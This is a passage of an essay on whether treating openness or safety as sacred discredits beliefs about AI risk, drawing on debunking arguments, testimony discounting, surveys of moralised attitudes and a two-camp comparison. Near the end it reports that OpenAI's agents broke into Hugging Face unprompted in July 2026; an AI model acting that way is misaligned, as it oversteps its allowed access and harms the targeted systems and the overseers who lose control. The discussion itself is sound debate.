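| 5% | 0.5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 24% | 2.4 | 12 | 24 |

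At 5%, even a perfect ban isn't worth the benefits lost. At 24%, a ban that prevents a tenth of the harm still isn't worth it, but one that prevents half is. So Priya would oppose a leaky ban both before and after the alarming test. To find out whether the test changed her view, one would have to ask her about a ban that prevents half the harm. If she still opposes it, she may value the lost benefits more highly than assumed here, and she ought to be able to say roughly how much.

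Doubts about enforcement also apply to some restrictions more than others. Nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. But until a developer publishes a model, only the developer has the weights, so a rule requiring independent tests before publication is much easier to enforce, at least on companies within the government's reach. The difficulty of enforcing a ban is therefore not a reason to oppose such tests.

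The main gap in that scheme is foreign developers, since most of the best open-weight models are Chinese. An American rule achieves little if Chinese companies keep publishing equally capable models. However, Uren reports that Beijing was considering controls on the export of new open-weight models. If China adopted them, the argument that someone else will publish anyway would be much weaker, and optimists who relied on it would have a reason to reconsider.

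## Does treating a value as sacred discredit the beliefs around it?

Some optimists changed their minds about AI in 2026 and others did not. Critics are tempted to attribute the second group's views to what its members hold sacred, and then to stop listening to them. Philosophers call such reasoning a debunking argument, meant to show that a belief is unjustified because its cause does not track the truth.

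Take Dana, an invented developer who holds openness sacred and believes that today's AI models are safe enough to publish. The argument against her goes like this:

1. Dana believes that AI is safe enough because this belief protects a value she holds sacred.
2. Believing whatever protects a sacred value is not a way of tracking the truth.
3. Someone who learns that her belief came from a process that doesn't track the truth is no longer justified in holding it.
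4. So once Dana learns where her belief came from, she is no longer justified in holding it.

Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, calls the first two steps the causal premise and the epistemic premise, and thinks that any plausible account of justification would accept something like the third. The conclusion follows from the premises, so any fault must lie in one of them. Egeland (2022), in *The Epistemology of Debunking Argumentation*, takes the same view of debunking arguments in general. Their success depends on the particular causal story, so a critic has to give one about Dana, not just about "the optimists".

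### The genetic fallacy

Rejecting a belief because of where it came from can look like a plain mistake. Some people have suggested that Karl Marx's ideas about alienation came from a painful skin disease that may cause self-loathing. Kahane uses this case to explain the genetic fallacy, which is to treat a claim's origin as settling whether the claim is true. Even if the medical story is right, workers may still be alienated, and a critic would have to find fault with Marx's reasons to reject his theory.

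But a belief's origins sometimes do matter. Suppose a man flips a coin to decide whether to believe that a bridge is safe. If he remembers this, he should drop the belief, because the coin has nothing to do with the bridge. A debunking argument avoids the genetic fallacy because it concludes only that the man lacks grounds for his belief, and the bridge may still be safe. Likewise, a successful argument against Dana would leave open how dangerous AI is.

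### What caused the belief

The first premise is a psychological claim, and the evidence for it is mixed. Baron and Spranca found that people who refused a trade-off on principle also tended to convince themselves that it was unnecessary. An advocate who would hate to choose between openness and safety has a motive to believe that open models are safe.

But people who declare a fact irrelevant, as the liberals did with the risk figures in Tetlock and colleagues' insurance experiment, don't need to deny it. Stallman would turn down a closed program even if it were better, so he doesn't have to pretend that it is worse.

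Showing that a sacred value played some part in a belief is not enough to discredit it. Kahane points out that Einstein might never have taken up physics if he had been a better musician, which is no reason to doubt relativity. For the premise to hold, the value has to explain Dana's belief so fully that evidence played no part. Perhaps she became interested in open models because she loved openness, and then spent five years reading evaluations of them. If the reasons she found are good and now sustain her belief, Kahane would call this post hoc justification, as opposed to post hoc rationalization, in which the motive that produced the belief also determines which reasons are chosen.

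The two cases look alike from outside because Dana cites the same evaluations in both. A critic could ask her to describe the strongest evaluation against her view. If she can do so fairly and explain why it didn't persuade her, her view probably rests partly on the evidence.

### Whether the process tracks the truth

Kahane's example of a belief that doesn't track the truth is a doting mother who admires whatever her son does and would have admired the opposite just as much. If Dana would call every model safe, her belief that any one of them is safe doesn't track the truth either.

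But a sacred value can also bring people closer to the truth, because they study what they care about. Debian's volunteers know a great deal about licences, partly because of their moral commitment. A movement's loyalties may also reflect experience. Open-source programmers remember that officials exaggerated the dangers of strong encryption, so they discount official warnings, and this habit served them well in the 1990s. It works less well for AISI's results, which are counts of the hacking tasks a model completed rather than officials' fears.

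So the second premise is true of some sacred values at some times. It is most plausible when the loyalty long predates the question, because nothing in the loyalty's history could have adapted it to that question.

### What to do on finding out

In 1961 the philosopher G. A. Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school. He later noticed that philosophers of his generation who trained at Oxford tended to accept the distinction between statements true by their meaning, such as "all bachelors are unmarried", and statements true because of the facts. Those who trained at Harvard tended to reject it, though both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen apparently believed in the distinction because of where he had studied, which is no reason to think it is sound.

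Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, tries to say when discovering what influenced a belief should shake that belief. It can't always, because upbringing and chance have influenced nearly everything anyone believes. Her main example is a case where it should. You read some data on pet therapy for elderly patients and find them convincing. The experimenters then tell you that they showed half the participants a video with hidden cues, and that everyone who saw the cues found the data convincing. They can't tell you which half you were in.

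Suppose you were 90% sure that the therapy worked, and would have been 50% sure without the data. You should stay at 90% if you saw no cues, but return to 50% if you did, because your reaction to the data was then worthless. If you give the two cases equal weight, you should be 70% sure. You can't avoid this by arguing that your belief in the therapy is correct and that you therefore missed the cues, because that argument assumes the belief is true.

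The experimenter might also have been exposed to hidden cues at some time, but she has no particular reason to think so. Anyone could be wrong, and Vavova thinks people need to revise a belief only when they have good reason to think it mistaken. That reason must be independent of the belief and of the arguments for it.

Hearing that sacred values sometimes distort judgement therefore gives Dana only a weak reason to doubt herself, especially since the experiments mostly tested students on subjects like hospitals and insurance. Her own record would be better evidence of her reliability. If she had assured people that eight earlier models were harmless, and criminals had soon done serious damage with five of them, she would have an independent reason to doubt her judgement of the ninth, which she could not answer by repeating her case for it.

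White, in *You just believe that because* (2010), argues that discoveries like Cohen's are worrying only because of something else, such as the disagreement they reveal. Vavova replies that if a dictator had brainwashed a whole country, the citizens should worry when they found out, even though nobody disagreed. This dispute makes little difference to the public debate about AI, where informed people openly disagree about the risk, but it matters more inside a movement. Members who hear no dissent may take the silence as a sign that they are right, when they have only made it difficult to dissent.

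Most optimists probably fall somewhere between the man with the coin and someone who has only followed the evidence. Yarandi (2023), in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, describes "gray cases", in which learning of an influence on a belief is worrying but doesn't justify giving the belief up. A person in a gray case still has a reason to look into the question again, and it is fair to ask Dana to do so.

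### The value itself

Critics who call openness or progress a religion may be attacking the value, the factual belief that AI is safe enough, or the credibility of the person who says so. Values seem the easiest of these to debunk, because people usually defend their most basic values by intuition and have little other support for them.

Verdon made an evolutionary debunking argument when he attributed the wish for human survival to natural selection, and Kahane's main objection applies to it. Evolution also shaped our dislike of pain and our care for our children, and presumably the curiosity and ambition that make progress attractive. Anyone who rejects a value because it evolved should therefore be ready to reject nearly all values.

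The philosopher Sharon Street made the sweeping version of this argument famous in her 2006 paper *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*. Suppose there are truths about value that don't depend on anyone's attitudes. If evolution shaped our values without regard to those truths, it would be a remarkable coincidence if our values matched them. If evolution instead favoured ancestors who grasped the truths, there should be good scientific evidence for it, but a simpler explanation is that certain values helped our ancestors survive and have children. Street concluded that there are no such independent truths. Kahane adds that debunking a value presupposes that such truths exist, since a process can't fail to track truths that aren't there.

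A critic who debunks openness in this way either discredits most other values too or has nothing to discredit. In any case, treating a value as sacred doesn't count against it. Some of Tetlock's participants held racial equality sacred, and that is no reason to think less of racial equality.

### The belief about risk

Some evidence about whether AI is safe enough doesn't depend on Dana. AISI's measurement of the gap between open and closed models, for example, is equally strong whether a devoted accelerationist or a sceptic quotes it. If the debunking argument succeeds, Dana loses her justification for the belief, but other people may still hold it for good reasons.

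Her failure doesn't support the opposite belief either. A smoke alarm with a dead battery stays silent whether or not there is a fire, so its silence is not evidence of safety or of fire.

Dana might reply that reasonable people can draw different conclusions from the same evidence, as some philosophers think, and that optimism is one of the reasonable responses. Vavova answers that a person may still be violating her own standards. If Dana wants a randomised trial before believing in a harm but accepts an anecdote as proof of a benefit, she is being unreasonable by her own standards.

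### The speaker's word

The debunking argument applies most strongly to testimony, because a listener who relies on Dana's word is relying on whatever produced it. Suppose the listener starts out 50% confident that a certain AI system is safe, as if it were picked at random from 200 systems, 100 of them safe. An enthusiast who would call 95 of the safe systems and 90 of the unsafe ones "safe" would be right 95 times out of 185, so her word should raise the listener's confidence only to about 51%. A more discerning speaker who would say it of 90 safe systems and 20 unsafe ones would be right 90 times out of 110, which should raise the listener's confidence to about 82%.

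| Speaker | Says "safe" when the system is safe | Says "safe" when it is not | Chance that it is safe, after "safe" | Chance that it is safe, after "not safe" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiast | 95% | 90% | 51% | 33% |
| Discerning speaker | 90% | 20% | 82% | 11% |

The enthusiast's reassurance is almost no evidence that a system is safe, but her warning is useful evidence of danger because she rarely gives one when a system is safe. The listener should discount her reassurance without treating it as false. After she gives it, the probability that the system is safe is 51%, which is the same as before or very slightly higher.

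It would take 28 enthusiasts, each forming a view independently, to move the listener as far as one discerning speaker would. Members of a movement who read the same posts and would be embarrassed to be called "decels" don't form their views independently, so the true number is higher.

No real advocate has a long enough record for us to calculate these percentages, but public statements offer some guidance. Buterin has named conditions under which he would want to shut down most of the world's computing power, while Andreessen acknowledges no serious danger from AI in his manifesto. A listener who knew nothing else about the two men should give more weight to reassurance from Buterin.

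How much to discount a speaker's claims doesn't depend on whether the speaker holds a value sacred. A lobbyist paid to call every model safe deserves the same discount as an enthusiast who does so because he holds openness sacred, and so does a volunteer who vouches for every release as a rule. Someone who holds openness sacred but reports test results accurately deserves no discount. Knowing that a speaker holds a value sacred helps a listener guess how the speaker will behave, but the speaker's past statements about safe and unsafe models are better evidence.

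Listeners can misuse the discount too. Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, observes that people often dismiss what others say by calling them biased, and asks how often this lets someone rationally keep a belief that others dispute. A listener who decides that Dana is biased because she thinks AI is safe has used the disputed belief to judge her, which Vavova's principle forbids. In 2002 the psychologist Emily Pronin and her co-workers found that people rated themselves as less prone to various biases than the average American, so most of us will probably apply the discount to other people first.

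### Good reasons and bad bargains

Dana can object that the critic has cause and effect backwards, because she came to hold openness sacred after seeing good reasons for it. Coleman found that this happens among free-software programmers. If the original reasons still support Dana's belief about AI, the first premise is false.

But reasons can go out of date. A programmer who concluded in 1999 that open code tends to be safer had a sensible argument, since more people can inspect it and fix its flaws. The argument is weaker for models, because nobody can yet read billions of weights as a programmer reads code. Someone who values openness for its results might notice this and reconsider, but they are less likely to check whether the argument still holds once openness has become sacred to them.

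Sacred commitments can also protect people from bad bargains. The economist Robert Frank argued in *Passions Within Reason* (1988) that people are harder to exploit when others know they may act on anger even against their own interests. If banks know that Ines, the voice-model developer, will publish any offer of money as an attempted bribe, they will probably stop making offers. A volunteer group that considered every offer on its merits might accept a bad one when it was short of money.

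This is a reason to refuse certain trades, but not to believe that a model is harmless. A man who would never sell his vote doesn't have to think his candidate is flawless. Dana can likewise refuse every payment to close a model and still be honest about what it can do. If she persuades herself that the model is harmless to make refusing feel easier, she no longer knows how her refusal might harm other people.

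A different objection is that the strength of an argument doesn't depend on who makes it. Gladstein's case for letting dissidents run AI on their own machines is as strong as its premises, however devoted he is to the cause. A listener who could check every step wouldn't need to know who was making the argument.

Few listeners can check a speaker's claims for themselves, and even those who do usually trust her choice of evidence. Suppose researchers ran 20 sound studies of a model and 15 gave alarming results. An advocate could accurately describe only the other five, and a listener who checked all five would still be misled. So the speaker's responsiveness to evidence matters even when she gives arguments, unless the listener knows about the evidence she left out.

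### Refusing to weigh consequences

A 2026 exchange concerned whether people who oppose AI on moral grounds can reasonably refuse to weigh consequences. *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, by the psychologists Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello, Michael Inzlicht and colleagues, found that most opponents would not change their minds even if AI proved beneficial. Oldemburgo de Mello (2026) then argued in *AI's Fiercest Critics Are Opting Out of the Conversations That Matters Most* that it would be harder to keep such critics in the conversation than to get AI's champions to build responsibly. A reader objected that the studies hadn't compared the two difficulties. That seems right, since surveys of the public can't show how hard it is to influence a company.

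Another reader asked whether it is always wrong to moralise. Inzlicht replied that people should moralise as little as possible and that, when they do, their judgements should respond to evidence. He accepted that some absolute duties are needed, but thought they easily lead people astray. For example, he noted that majorities in many populations have considered homosexuality an abomination, and that such an absolute judgement leaves no room for refutation.

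Oldemburgo de Mello was less worried about moralising in itself. She pointed out that some of the most ideologically extreme people also know the most about politics, and said she wanted AI's moral critics to engage fully. She thought AI companies, with their money and lobbyists, could easily brush off critics who get their facts wrong. One reader suggested that people may turn to moral language because nobody listened to them before. This reader said that when the Pope raised moral concerns about AI, a venture capitalist answered that government was the real danger and an economist treated the statement as a bid for status.

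The August follow-up, *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?* (Oldemburgo de Mello, 2026), addresses this question. According to Inzlicht's introduction, Oldemburgo de Mello agrees that an absolute moral objection to AI could be reasonable, and asks whether it is, given what we know about AI and about how moralising works.

In an interview, Cantarini's *Entrevista com Prof. Luciano Floridi*, the philosopher Luciano Floridi says that no crisis could justify even one case of torture, but that privacy and safety are not absolute in this way. The ban on torture is a rule about what people may do to each other, so someone can accept it without believing that torture never yields useful information. An optimist can hold the same kind of rule. Stallman can refuse to write a licence that controls what users do, whatever good it might achieve, and he need not be wrong about any fact.

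"AI is safe enough" is a claim about what will happen and whether the benefits are worth the harm, not a rule about what people may do. Someone who refuses to weigh consequences can still forbid or permit things on principle, but has no way to find out whether that claim is true.

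## Does the argument count equally against both camps?

A safety campaigner who refuses to weigh consequences can't find out whether AI is too dangerous, either. Each camp accuses the other of this refusal, often by calling the other's beliefs a religion.

### Rival religions

Andreessen made the charge in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), an essay his firm, a16z, published a few months before his manifesto. He writes that worry about AI killing everyone has grown into a cult. As evidence he quotes Wikipedia's definition of millenarianism with his own comments in brackets. Millenarians expect a fundamental transformation of society, which a devoted group will bring about or survive. In the brackets, Andreessen identifies the transformation as the arrival of AI, the believers as "AI risk doomers", and the dramatic events they look to as bans on AI and air strikes on data centres.

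The same template could describe accelerationists, who also expect AI to transform everything and think a small group of builders will bring this about. Andreessen calls the development and spread of AI a "moral obligation" in the same essay.

The philosopher Émile Torres makes the same accusation against doomers and accelerationists. In 2023 Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping beliefs about the future, including effective altruism and transhumanism, which seeks to overcome the limits of the human body and mind through technology. According to Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?*, Torres considers the bundle a secular religion that promises immortality and a paradise without suffering, and that drives the race to build artificial general intelligence. The two camps have a "clash of eschatologies",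 or rival accounts of how the world ends, but Torres thinks both ultimately want to colonise space and build a vast civilisation there.

Torres has some evidence that these ideas influenced the industry. Altman has said that Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known doomer, got many people interested in artificial general intelligence and played a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. Many of Anthropic's founders had ties to effective altruism, and so did its early backers. But the origins of two companies don't explain why the whole industry is racing now. The hope of profit would explain much of that, even at companies whose founders never thought about immortality.

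Seth Lazar, a philosopher who studies AI, told Religion News Service that the framework is "highly polemical" and ignores other strands in AI's history. Ozy Brennan, a writer from the rationalist community that grew up around Yudkowsky's web forum, objects to being grouped with Andreessen. Brennan says Andreessen expects AI to change the world about as much as the internet did, while many safety advocates think it could kill everyone or rebuild the solar system. If Brennan is right, the camps disagree about how powerful AI will become, which evidence can help settle.

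Torres also predicts that any attempt to build this techno-utopia will end in human extinction. Andreessen could fit that into his brackets too, since Torres is a former believer warning that a false faith is leading humanity to its doom.

Suppose the people of a village believe that the mountain above them will soon erupt. They hold meetings, urge their neighbours to leave, and move to a camp where they expect to survive. They fit the definition of millenarians quite well, but they would fit it equally well whether or not an eruption was coming, so the description is no evidence about whether they are right.

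Andreessen partly concedes this, writing that it isn't sufficient to "identify the actors and impugn their motives". He impugns the doomers' motives anyway, arguing that their position is too extreme and unscientific to deserve the usual courtesy.

The charge does more harm when people use it to assign blame. In 2026 a man threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Altman's home in San Francisco. Prosecutors charged a 20-year-old who had called himself an "AI safetyist" and cited Yudkowsky's influence. His parents and lawyer say he has a history of mental illness. Andreessen wrote the same day that those who preach "an apocalypse cult" bear moral and legal responsibility for their followers' violence. Safety advocates, including Yudkowsky, overwhelmingly condemned the attack, though Yudkowsky put some of the blame on accelerationists. The attack is not evidence about how dangerous AI is, whoever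 is to blame for it.

### What surveys have found about opponents

Psychologists have measured some of what the two camps accuse each other of. *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, by Oldemburgo de Mello and five co-authors, reports surveys that apply much the same test to AI as the survey of opposition to genetically engineered food applied to that technology. Yoel Inbar worked on both. The paper was still under review when the podcast episode *The Moral Dilemmas of AI with Michael Inzlicht* listed it in 2026.

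The researchers first examined 69,890 news headlines from 2018 to 2024 and found only slightly more moral language about AI than about genetically modified food and vaccines. Moral language about AI rose most sharply within weeks of ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. Moral words can praise as well as condemn, so these figures don't show which side was moralising.

They then surveyed representative samples of Americans about uses of AI such as art, chatbots, legal tools and romantic companions. Between 6% and 44% opposed the use outright, depending on the use. Most of these opponents said their view would not change even if the AI proved beneficial. Most also said that the amount of use made no difference and that their objection held everywhere.

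A majority of opponents can still be a small part of the public. If 60% of opponents were unmoved by benefits, that 60% would be less than 4% of the public for the least opposed use and about 26% for the most opposed.

People's moral attitudes to different uses of AI were so closely correlated that one general attitude fitted the data best, but opponents usually gave practical reasons. In a summary of the paper, the researchers conclude that when someone's three reasons against AI each fail under mild scrutiny, "you're probably not watching someone think". This debunking argument goes further than the data, because someone who distrusts AI companies would also dislike most of their products and have several practical complaints about them.

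The researchers invited participants back 75 and 573 days later for a grading task in which using AI would benefit them. People who had scored one standard deviation higher on moralisation used AI 42% less. The task can't have caused answers people had already given, but a third factor, such as a general dislike of new software, could have caused both the higher scores and the lower AI use.

These surveys dealt with opponents of everyday AI uses, who are mostly not the people who fear a catastrophe. Someone may find an AI girlfriend disgusting and have no opinion about extinction, and a safety researcher may use chatbots all day. The surveys also don't report asking enthusiasts the equivalent question, whether they would still support an application if it proved harmful. The abstract of another version mentions a comparison of supporters' and opponents' reasoning but reports insensitivity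 to consequences only for opponents. The findings therefore can't show that opponents are more dogmatic than supporters.

Inzlicht, a co-author, called AI "normal technology", despite "all the hype and doom", when he introduced an essay by Oldemburgo de Mello. His view is no reason to reject the results, but researchers who were more worried about AI might have thought of testing the enthusiasts.

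Other research finds that the public responds more to consequences. Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2026), in *Public acceptance of various ways to use and treat AI*, studied 589 Americans' views of 100 applications. Ratings of five qualities (risk, benefit, dishonesty, unnaturalness and accountability) predicted 91.4% of the variation in how acceptable the applications were. This result is compatible with a minority who ignore consequences, because even if one person in ten rejected every application, the answers of the other nine could still make the averages follow risk and benefit.

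The closest thing to a two-sided test is a survey of 197 people in *Diverse Perspectives on AI* (Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues, 2025). Participants considered five uses of AI, such as an AI lawyer or a nutrition planner, and said whether each should be developed and why. Supporters then completed a sentence beginning "should not be developed if", and opponents completed one beginning "should be developed if".

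Both sides gave conditions for changing their minds. About 53% of the answers concerned how well the system worked, and 42% concerned its effects on society, such as lost jobs. People usually gave cost-benefit reasons, but rule-based reasons were more common for the least popular uses than for others. They made up 30% of the reasons about an AI primary-school teacher, which only about 38% of participants wanted developed. Supporters could be absolute too. One favoured an AI lifestyle coach but would change their mind if "it caused harm to even one person".

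Mun and colleagues suggest that supporters of AI may have few established rules in its favour to cite. Their method could also hide fixed views, because asking people to complete a sentence about what would change their minds encourages them to name something, even if nothing would. The respondents were not deciding whether to risk a catastrophe.

### A questionnaire for both camps

A fair test would ask active members of both camps the same questions about the same policy, such as a law that requires independent safety tests before a company publishes the weights of its most capable models.

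The questions would have to mention outcomes. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of public attitudes in nine countries, measured principled opposition to autonomous weapons with statements, including one that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. The researchers warn that such statements can't show whether someone's opposition depends on results. For that, a survey has to vary factors such as the weapons' performance and the harm to civilians.

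The two versions of the argument must also address opposite positions. Few optimists would agree that people must build AI whatever the harm, since hardly anyone believes in an unlimited duty to build something. The natural opposite of "never allow it" is "never restrict it", and some optimists come close to that view.

| What the item tests | For someone who opposes the law | For someone who supports the law |
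|---|---|---|
| Consequences | "I would oppose this law however much harm untested models did." | "I would support this law however little harm untested models did." |
| Quantity | "It makes no difference whether the law would save 10 lives a year or 10,000." | "It makes no difference whether the law would cost 10 lives a year, by delaying cures, or 10,000." |
| Offence | "I would think less of an ally who suggested accepting a weaker version." | "I would think less of an ally who suggested accepting a weaker version." |
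| Compensation | "Would you accept the law if the government paid developers for the delay?" | "Would you drop the law if developers paid for safety research instead?" |
| Evidence | "What test result would double your estimate of the danger?" | "What test result would halve your estimate of the danger?" |

Half the participants should name their own limit on the quantity item, and the other half should say yes or no to a series of numbers. In Bartels and Medin's dam problem, switching between these formats reversed the result.

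If 60% of one camp and 45% of the other were unmoved by consequences, a survey of about 170 people from each camp would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The harder task would be finding 170 committed accelerationists who answer honestly, because campaigners know it looks bad to say that no consequences would change their mind.

Offering people money to read opposing arguments would help show whether one camp is more open to them than the other. In 2017 the psychologists Jeremy Frimer, Linda Skitka and Matt Motyl offered people on both sides of the American debate about same-sex marriage a chance to win extra money if they read arguments from the other side. Most people declined, and liberals and conservatives did so at similar rates. Researchers could make the same offer to accelerationists, using the best safety paper of the year, and to safety campaigners, using the best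 case for open weights. If one camp were much more willing to read, that would be better evidence of its openness than what its members say about themselves.

### How moral language affects compromise

Andreessen has called slowing AI "a form of murder", and safety campaigners accuse AI companies of gambling with everyone's lives. Kodapanakkal, Brandt and colleagues (2022), in *Moral frames are persuasive and moralize attitudes*, tested how this kind of language affects people who hear it.

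In three experiments, with 2,151, 1,590 and 1,015 participants, Americans read a message about a new technology, either crime surveillance or software that screens job applicants. A moral message called the technology harmful, unfair or a threat to liberty. A practical message called it expensive and inefficient, and a control message only described it.

Moral and practical arguments turned people against the technology to a similar degree. But the moral arguments made people connect their view more closely with right and wrong, while the practical ones weakened that connection. The weakening was clear in the two experiments on hiring software and only marginal in the one on surveillance.

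In the third experiment, participants played a bargaining game for money. Kodapanakkal and colleagues told each player that their partner held the opposite view. The players chose among six policies, from full use of the software to none, and got a deal only if both picked the same one. People who had read the moral message offered less to the other side than people who had read the neutral description. The effect was small. If you picked one person at random from each group, the reader of the moral message would be less generous about 55% of the time. The practical message didn't make people more generous than the neutral description.

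The researchers suspect that moral messages lead people to see an issue as a moral one by provoking anger and disgust, since readers of those messages reported more of both. They tested only messages against a technology, so nobody knows whether calling AI a moral obligation makes optimists less willing to compromise. It seems likely, since supporters can feel anger too. Both camps could probably persuade as many people with practical arguments as with moral ones, and leave them more willing to compromise.

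### The camps marker by marker

Until someone runs the questionnaire, the best way to compare the camps is by what their members have said and done. The safety camp is as varied as the optimists.

In a 2023 article in Time magazine, Yudkowsky called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs, enforced if necessary by air strikes on data centres that break the rules. He would accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent an AI catastrophe. This is an extreme position, but it is a tragic trade-off that weighs lives against lives, and he made it openly. He also suggested an exception for narrow AI systems that work only on biology, then said he would give it up if it complicated the rule. Someone who held the rule because it was useful, rather than sacred, might well say the same.

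Stop AI, a protest group, goes further and wants a permanent ban on building superintelligence. Police have arrested some of its members for blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices. A permanent ban would stay in place however low the risk fell. Suppose that a one-year delay would cause 1 million deaths by making cures arrive later, but would cut the risk of extinction by only 1 in 100 million. It would have to cut the risk by 1 in 8,000 to save as many people alive today as it killed. Someone who still insists on the delay must be counting the many people who might live in the future, or must believe that nobody has the right to impose such a risk at all.

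Anthropic, at the other end, dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, Semafor reported in February 2026, and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. A company that held safety sacred would have found this very hard to do. The change fits commercial interest, since Anthropic would lose customers during a pause, but it also fits a judgement that pausing alone achieves little if a less careful rival takes over. Meta's decision to close its leading model was similarly ambiguous. Amodei also opposes a blanket ban on open weights, though open models compete with Anthropic's.

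Both camps express anger. Clarke, in *Why E/Acc Feels Psychopathic*, quotes two optimists' reactions to a free month-long residency for people who want to make videos about the dangers of AI. Andreessen called AI doomerism a "Berkeley lifestyle grift". Verdon called the project "evil" and predicted it would cause mass anxiety more dangerous than AI products themselves. Verdon at least gave a reason based on consequences, though he offered no estimate.

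Brennan told Religion News Service about parties in the safety camp where half the guests think the other half are "driving humanity extinct". Some of Brennan's friends work at Anthropic, while other acquaintances regard the company as part of the problem. Tetlock's model predicts this kind of anger at one's own side, but it also predicts a wish to avoid the offenders, and these guests still attend the same parties.

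| Marker | Optimists | Safety camp |
|---|---|---|
| Names a point at which to yield | Buterin and the Manhattan Institute do; Andreessen and Verdon don't | Anthropic sets conditions for a pause; Stop AI wants a permanent ban |
| Responds to numbers | AI Frontiers would weigh risks against benefits; Verdon says the lost benefit is beyond estimate | Many argue from estimated probabilities; some reject any level of risk |
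| Takes offence at a trade | "Murder" and "evil", but Verdon debates his opponents | Some regard colleagues at AI companies as complicit, but still socialise with them |
| Hardens when offered compensation | No good test | No good test |
| Keeps the commitment at a cost | Debian's volunteers gave years of unpaid work; Meta closed its best model | Kokotajlo risked most of his wealth; Anthropic loosened its pledge |

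Daniel Kokotajlo, in the last row, left OpenAI in 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said it would not take such shares back. No leading accelerationist seems to have faced a comparable choice, which may reflect luck more than character.

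The table relies on prominent people and on examples someone thought worth reporting, so it can't show how common each attitude is. But it makes it hard to argue that only one camp has people who refuse to weigh consequences.

### Should listeners discount one camp more?

Some people accept that both camps have sacred values and still think that the debunking argument counts more heavily against one of them.

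The argument could count more against one camp if more of its members had closed minds. A critic of accelerationism can point to Verdon's idea that the universe favours acceleration, which no evidence about AI could refute. An accelerationist can answer that a person who gives extinction infinite weight is just as closed to evidence about benefits. Both are right about some people, but nobody has counted how many such people each camp has.

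Even if one camp had more spokespeople who give every AI system the same verdict, knowing a speaker's camp would help a listener much less than knowing whether that speaker's verdict ever changes. Suppose 60% of one camp's spokespeople always give the same verdict, compared with 30% of the other's, and everyone else is right nine times in ten. A listener who is 50% confident in a camp's usual verdict, then hears it from an unknown member, should become 60% confident for the first camp and about 72% for the second. If the listener knew which kind of speaker it was, the figure in either camp would be 50% for one who always gives that verdict and 90% for one who doesn't.

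Money is another possible reason for treating the two camps unequally. Andreessen borrows economists' distinction between the Baptists, who sincerely wanted Prohibition, and the bootleggers, who got rich from it. He thinks campaigns to regulate AI also combine believers and profiteers, and writes that anyone paid "to foster AI panic" is "probably a Bootlegger". By that rule, an investor whose fortune depends on AI is probably a bootlegger too when arguing for acceleration.

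The safety camp can reply that the sums are very unequal. In 2025 Leading the Future, the optimists' political network, raised about six times what Anthropic gave to Public First Action the following February. Optimists can answer that Anthropic is a large company and that strict rules may hurt its smaller rivals more. They can add that the careers of people who work on AI risk depend on there being a risk. But people who were already worried about AI are the most likely to choose such a career, just as people who were already excited about it are the most likely to invest.

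Unequal funding is a good reason to correct for how often each side's argument is repeated. An argument that a listener has heard six times as often because somebody paid to repeat it still counts once. The most useful statements are those that go against the speaker's interests, such as Kokotajlo's criticism of OpenAI and Buterin's proposal to cut the world's computing power.

A more philosophical argument holds that the camps make different kinds of claims. The safety camp forecasts that AI may cause a catastrophe, which is either true or false, while right-to-compute campaigners claim a right. A campaigner might say that a debunking argument works only against forecasts, and so counts only against the safety camp. A safety researcher might say that the difference favours the safety camp, because people can check and revise a forecast, whereas a claim of right can't be tested against evidence.

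Both replies assume that each camp makes only one kind of claim. Andreessen, though, makes many forecasts, such as that technology doesn't destroy jobs "and never will". Anyone who says that nobody may gamble with other people's lives without their consent is claiming a right. A listener should separate forecasts from claims about rights and ask for evidence for each forecast, whoever made it.

Forecasts from the two camps are not equally easy to check. Andreessen reasonably asks what would falsify the prediction that AI will kill everyone, and how anyone would know that the danger was getting close. A year without a catastrophe is some evidence against doom, but not much. Suppose you think it equally likely that there is no danger and that there is a 5% chance of catastrophe every year. Your confidence in the second view should fall from 50% to about 46% after three quiet years, and to about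 26% after 20.

Many in the safety camp expect the danger to begin only with systems more capable than today's. Years without a disaster before then would be almost no evidence for or against this view, so people who hold it ought to say which capabilities they have in mind. The leading AI companies' safety policies do this for dangers such as hacking and biological weapons. Campaigners who say only that superintelligence will kill everyone do not answer Andreessen's question.

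He made a checkable forecast of his own in the same essay. He said that AI has no goals, that people control it, and that it is no more likely to come alive than a toaster. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone telling them to. Whether or not the agents were alive, the attack counts against his assurance that AI will stay under control, though it doesn't show that AI will try to kill people. The safety camp should likewise accept good news, such as the trial in which AI gave novices no significant help with laboratory work.

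### Unequal costs of error

The strongest argument for treating the camps differently is that a mistake by the safety camp would delay some cures and some prosperity, whereas if the optimists are wrong and AI kills everyone, nobody can correct the mistake.

This is an argument about what to do, and it gives no reason to believe one side's testimony more than the other's. People are right to leave a building when the fire alarm sounds, even when they think it is probably a false alarm, but that doesn't justify concluding that there is a fire.

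Suppose an unnecessary restriction would cause a loss of C, and a necessary one would prevent a net loss of H. Restricting is better on average if the probability of danger is above C/(C + H). If the two losses are equal, that threshold is 50%. If a missed danger is ten times as bad as a needless restriction, it is about 9%, and if it is 1,000 times as bad, about 0.1%. Two people who agree that the risk is 5% can therefore support different policies without either being dogmatic.

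Optimists have a good reply: the argument can justify almost anything. A one-in-a-billion chance of killing 8 billion people is an average loss of eight lives, and people can imagine a chance that small for any new technology. The safety camp answers that its estimates are far higher than one in a billion. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median answer was a 5% chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of control. Researchers have no track record of forecasting extinctions, so the figure is weak evidence of the true risk, but it shows that the worry isn't confined to a few people.

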